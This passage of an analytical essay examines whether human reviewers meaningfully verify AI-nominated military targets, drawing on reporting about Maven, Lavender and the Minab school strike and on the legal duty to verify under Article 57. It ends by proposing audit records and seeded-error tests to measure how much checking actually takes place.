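The US military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, puts more than 179 data feeds on one map and can suggest targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the program in 2026, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, and could see little of why the software had marked them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

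His change of mind looks like the learned carelessness that Manzey's group proposed, but a sensible person might also respond this way to a long run of correct nominations. The account does not include the information needed to tell which it was: how often Maven was right, whether he found out what happened to the targets, and whether he looked at the imagery before clicking.

GZERO Media describe AI as speeding up the steps before anyone authorises a strike, so an operator who accepts an object may only be passing it to the next reviewer. If he accepts it wrongly, the mistake wastes the reviewer's time when the reviewer checks the object, but could lead to deaths when the reviewer assumes the operator has already checked it.

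Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, to Yuval Abraham, who reported their accounts in +972 Magazine in April 2024. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Abraham's sources also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong.

The Israeli military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The reply and the testimony could both be accurate, because a busy officer may not make the examination that a directive requires. The reply gave no figures for time spent or names rejected, which would help show how often that happened.

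What the officer checked matters more than how long the check took, although most of the argument about Lavender has been over the 20 seconds spent on each name. Suppose 10 of every 100 names are wrong, and one of those 10 is a woman's. Checking only that the target is a man removes that name and leaves nine wrong names among 99, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 9. Spending ten minutes on the same check would not lower it further, but spending 20 seconds on a recent report of what the person did might lower it a good deal.

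### Statements from officials

American officials have mostly talked about who makes targeting decisions and how quickly. According to GZERO Media, the military says commanders always make the final decision. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Both statements could be true even if a commander approved every nomination without examining any of them.

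Members of Congress may not know more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that committee leaders did not know how AI was being used in the Iran war, though Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that strikes have a human in the loop. Few people dispute that a person is present, but his remark does not cover how that person checks a target.

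Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the same committee in May that the war had brought a fourfold increase in users and had cut the time it takes to synchronise targeting in the Middle East. He described the tools as a way to amplify human judgement. Whether they do depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check targets or to strike more of them, and a figure for speed alone does not show which.

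### The time budget

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. This was probably the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several research institutes. The commission also put Abraham's article on Lavender into its record.

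Whether people can keep up depends on how many nominations they have to review and how long each one takes. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Reviewing 5,000 nominations at 20 seconds each takes about 28 person-hours, which four people could manage in an eight-hour shift. At ten minutes each, it takes 833 person-hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

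But 5,000 is a capacity, and it doesn't show how many nominations Maven produced on any day or how many of them were approved by people. The number of targets struck gives a better idea of the minimum reviewing the Iran war required.

| Targets in a day | Review at 20 seconds each | Review at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 28 hours | 833 hours |
| 1,000 (first 24 hours of the war) | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
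| 500 (average over one 96-hour period) | 2.8 hours | 83 hours |
| 350 (rough average over the first month) | 1.9 hours | 58 hours |

The 96-hour figure comes from a sworn Pentagon declaration, quoted by Just Security, that describes strikes on "2,000 distinct targets". The monthly average comes from the 11,000 targets that the Trump administration claimed by the war's 32nd day, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. At that average, seven or eight people, each working one shift a day, could have spent ten minutes on every target. A large military command could presumably find that many people, so the pace alone did not make a ten-minute check impossible.

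These hours are minimums, because reviewers also spend time on nominations they reject. If the predictive value were 15 percent, as in the earlier example of rare launchers, they would have to examine about 6,600 nominations to find 1,000 real targets. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,100 hours. The ten minutes is also only an illustration, since checking a sharp picture of a truck may take a few seconds and finding out who occupies a building can take a day.

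Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, assuming ordinary working hours, the time per target fell from between 50 and 100 hours to about two and a half minutes. Even if that one person worked 12 hours every day, it would be about five minutes.

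Sankar was promoting his company's product. He was also describing planning in general, so other people may have verified the targets separately. If they didn't, those few minutes had to cover verification as well as choosing a weapon, setting priorities and the rest of the planning, which would leave little time to open a second source.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry.

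Earlier reports had blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. According to a New York Times report summarised in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, had built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

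The officials who spoke to Bloomberg agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but they also listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since people had let the entry go out of date and others later expected the software to catch such errors.

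Centcom's staff would probably have learned nothing from checking the recommendation against the database, because the recommendation came from the same entry they would have checked. Checking it against imagery could also have missed the error. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* lists outdated imagery among the contributing causes. If a reviewer's picture dated from before 2016, when a barrier and a separate entrance were added, it would have shown a single military compound, as the entry described. A click log would have recorded that the reviewer checked the image, even though the check could not have exposed the error.

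Checking a newer picture would have tested whether the school was still part of the base. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Minab was therefore an easier case than the clinic in the earlier example, which might have no visible sign of its new use. One analyst had noticed changes to the site by 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Reuters later found the school in Iranian business listings. A two-minute search for each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 33 person-hours.

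Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they commonly requested a computer comparison of old and new images. This meant that the best test was used only on targets somebody already suspected. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect this target and request the comparison that might have changed their minds. Running the comparison on every fixed target would avoid this problem.

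Some Centcom staff mistakenly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, so they presumably took the absence of a flag as a good sign. This is reliance on the aid's silence, as defined at the start, and it is a different failure from accepting a label too quickly. Suppose 2 percent of target entries are out of date. If the software flags 80 percent of those and never raises a false flag, an entry without a flag has about a 0.4 percent chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't look for old entries, the chance is still 2 percent.

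A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The function could help where two connected sources disagree, but it could not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had first connected the system that held it.

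The inquiry's findings remain unofficial. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Centcom would lead a formal investigation (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). By September, officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, according to The Straits Times, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished.

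### A correct detection of the wrong target

An attack can also be a mistake even when the aid identifies the object correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

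Anyone who checked the detection against the video would have seen a vehicle, as the software had labeled it. If the survivor is right, the error was in classifying the vehicle as enemy, which the software had not done. Manson says that early in the project Microsoft gave up on finer categories and had its algorithms sort objects only into people and vehicles. A reviewer can almost always confirm such a label, but doing so shows very little about whether an attack is lawful.

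Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He reports more civilian harm after that and no evidence that Maven reduced it. His data measure outcomes, so they can't show whether reviewers checked less. Civilian deaths can also rise because there are more strikes or because commanders accept greater risk.

### The legal duty to verify

The main legal text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which also binds states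 that have not joined the treaty.

The article doesn't specify how long a check must take or which sources it must use. Several states declared when they joined the treaty that they understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty is therefore stricter than the cost rule in one way, because tedium alone doesn't make a check unfeasible. A commander can still argue that waiting would have let the enemy escape or strike first.

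At Minab, this argument depends on who created the time pressure. The administration had ordered an overwhelming assault to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and officials said the order left less time to finalise targets. But the school had been separate from the base for almost a decade, so the United States could have checked it at any time before the war. Surprise may have been a genuine military consideration, but it did not require hitting every target on the first day. A commander could have delayed strikes on targets with old entries until someone had checked a new image.

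In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not met the duty at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not binding, and the Defense Department declined to comment on it. A senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians, but an attacker can intend to hit a naval base and still fail to verify that the building is part of one.

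Better software may also change what is feasible. A commander could plausibly say there was no time to compare satellite images for 1,000 targets when each comparison took an analyst an hour, but that is much harder to say if a computer can do it in seconds. A military that uses AI to find targets faster will struggle to explain why it could not also use AI to look for reasons not to attack them.

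The bill described by Axios would go further than existing policy by requiring commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The outdated database entry on Minab would seem to qualify as such a source, since people had compiled it. A rule requiring a recent source, independent of the one behind the nomination, would better serve the bill's purpose.

### Rubber stamp or last step

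Critics who speak of rubber-stamping cite the short checking times, the artillery targeter's repeated clicks and the Lavender officer's description of his own work. The Lavender officer's account is their strongest evidence, because someone who confirms only that a target is male would presumably approve any man on the list. As a check on whether the person was a militant, this meets the definition of rubber-stamping. But the evidence comes from a few officers describing their own practice, and it can't show how many of their colleagues did the same.

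The best counterargument is that the final approval is only a small part of the checking. Albergotti describes a list of fixed targets that the United States has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in the process. A commander who approves a target in 20 seconds may be relying on days of their work. If five reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, about 1 error in 400 gets past all of them.

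The calculation fails when the reviewers share a source. All five can do their jobs well and still pass the same outdated entry, because a lawyer who asks whether a naval facility is a lawful target will correctly answer yes. A long chain can also make each person less careful, as it did for some of the pairs in the inspection experiments. The final approver may never learn that the others were also relying on someone else. The chain at Minab had lost one of its more independent members, the team that works to prevent civilian harm. The Pentagon had cut such teams by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one.

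One person giving ten minutes to each of 1,000 targets would need about 21 eight-hour days, while ten people would need about two. A proper review of civilian risk would take longer than ten minutes. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, partly because of staffing and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

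The argument from earlier checks also applies better to some targets than to others. A building that has been on a list for ten years may have passed many reviews, but it may also have become a school since it was listed. Information about a vehicle that software detected a few minutes ago can't be out of date by years, but few people will have examined it before the final approval. Manson mentions a case in the Ukraine war in which American analysts reported a suspected mobile missile launcher and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. That left enough time for a ten-minute check, though possibly no one made one. For a newly detected target, the final approval may be almost the only check, so a quick click is more worrying.

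Article 57 places the duty to check targets on whoever plans or decides on the attack. A commander may have to rely on other people's checks, since nobody can examine 1,000 targets in a day. But that reliance is reasonable only if he knows what the earlier approvals meant. If the artillery targeter clicked "accept" to mean "worth a closer look" and the commander read it as "verified", both could have acted in good faith on a target that no one had checked.

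### Records that would decide the dispute

Both sides accept that many final approvals are quick, so timing them again would not settle much. They disagree about what happened before those approvals and about what the approver would have done with contrary evidence. Four kinds of records would help resolve this disagreement.

| Record | Result that would support rubber-stamping | Result that would support a last step after real checks |
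|---|---|---|
| Images and documents opened | Nobody at any stage opened a source that could have exposed an error | Earlier reviewers opened such sources and passed on what they found |
| Viewing time | Every stage was faster than the quickest adequate check | Final approvals were quick, but earlier reviews were not |
| Rejections | Reviewers passed nominations that a later audit found to be wrong | Reviewers rejected most wrong nominations early and gave reasons |
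| Seeded errors | Planted errors passed through the whole chain | Earlier reviewers stopped most planted errors |

People use Maven by clicking on a screen, so recording what they open should not be technically hard. A log would need the date and origin of each source as well as its name. Without them, an investigator would count an old picture of the Minab compound as a completed check. Reviewers would also have to record work they did outside the system, such as a phone call to someone who knows the area, or the log would understate how carefully they had checked.

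Rejection figures need to be read alongside an audit, because a high acceptance rate can simply mean that the aid is accurate. Auditors would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of approved nominations, using sources the original reviewers had not used. Auditing 300 approvals at four hours each would take 1,200 hours, or about a week's work for 30 people. If the auditors found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1 percent, but that could still mean as many as 110 mistakes among 11,000 targets.

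Of the four records, only seeded errors directly test what a reviewer would have done if the evidence had been against the target. If the experimenter inserts a false nomination just before the final approval, it tests only the last person, who may accept it because he reasonably believes that others have checked it. Inserting it at the start tests the whole chain, and the record of who stopped it shows where the checking takes place. Some seeded errors should resemble the pipe truck, where a good picture is enough to reveal the mistake, and others should resemble Minab, where the file is consistent and only a newer source reveals it.

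High volume makes this test quicker than it would be in most jobs. If one error were planted for every 50 real nominations, a system that handles 1,000 nominations a day would include 299 planted errors in 15 days. Catching all 299 would show with 95 percent confidence that the chain misses no more than 1 percent of errors of that kind, and even one miss would lengthen the test. Because planting false targets in a live system is dangerous, there is good reason to begin with exercises, though people who know that no one can die may check less carefully, or more carefully because they expect a test.

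When a planted error gets through, the other records and a few questions right afterwards would help show whether the reviewers didn't look, didn't take in what they saw, or saw the problem and approved the target anyway. An army might give reviewers more time in the first two cases and more authority to refuse in the third.
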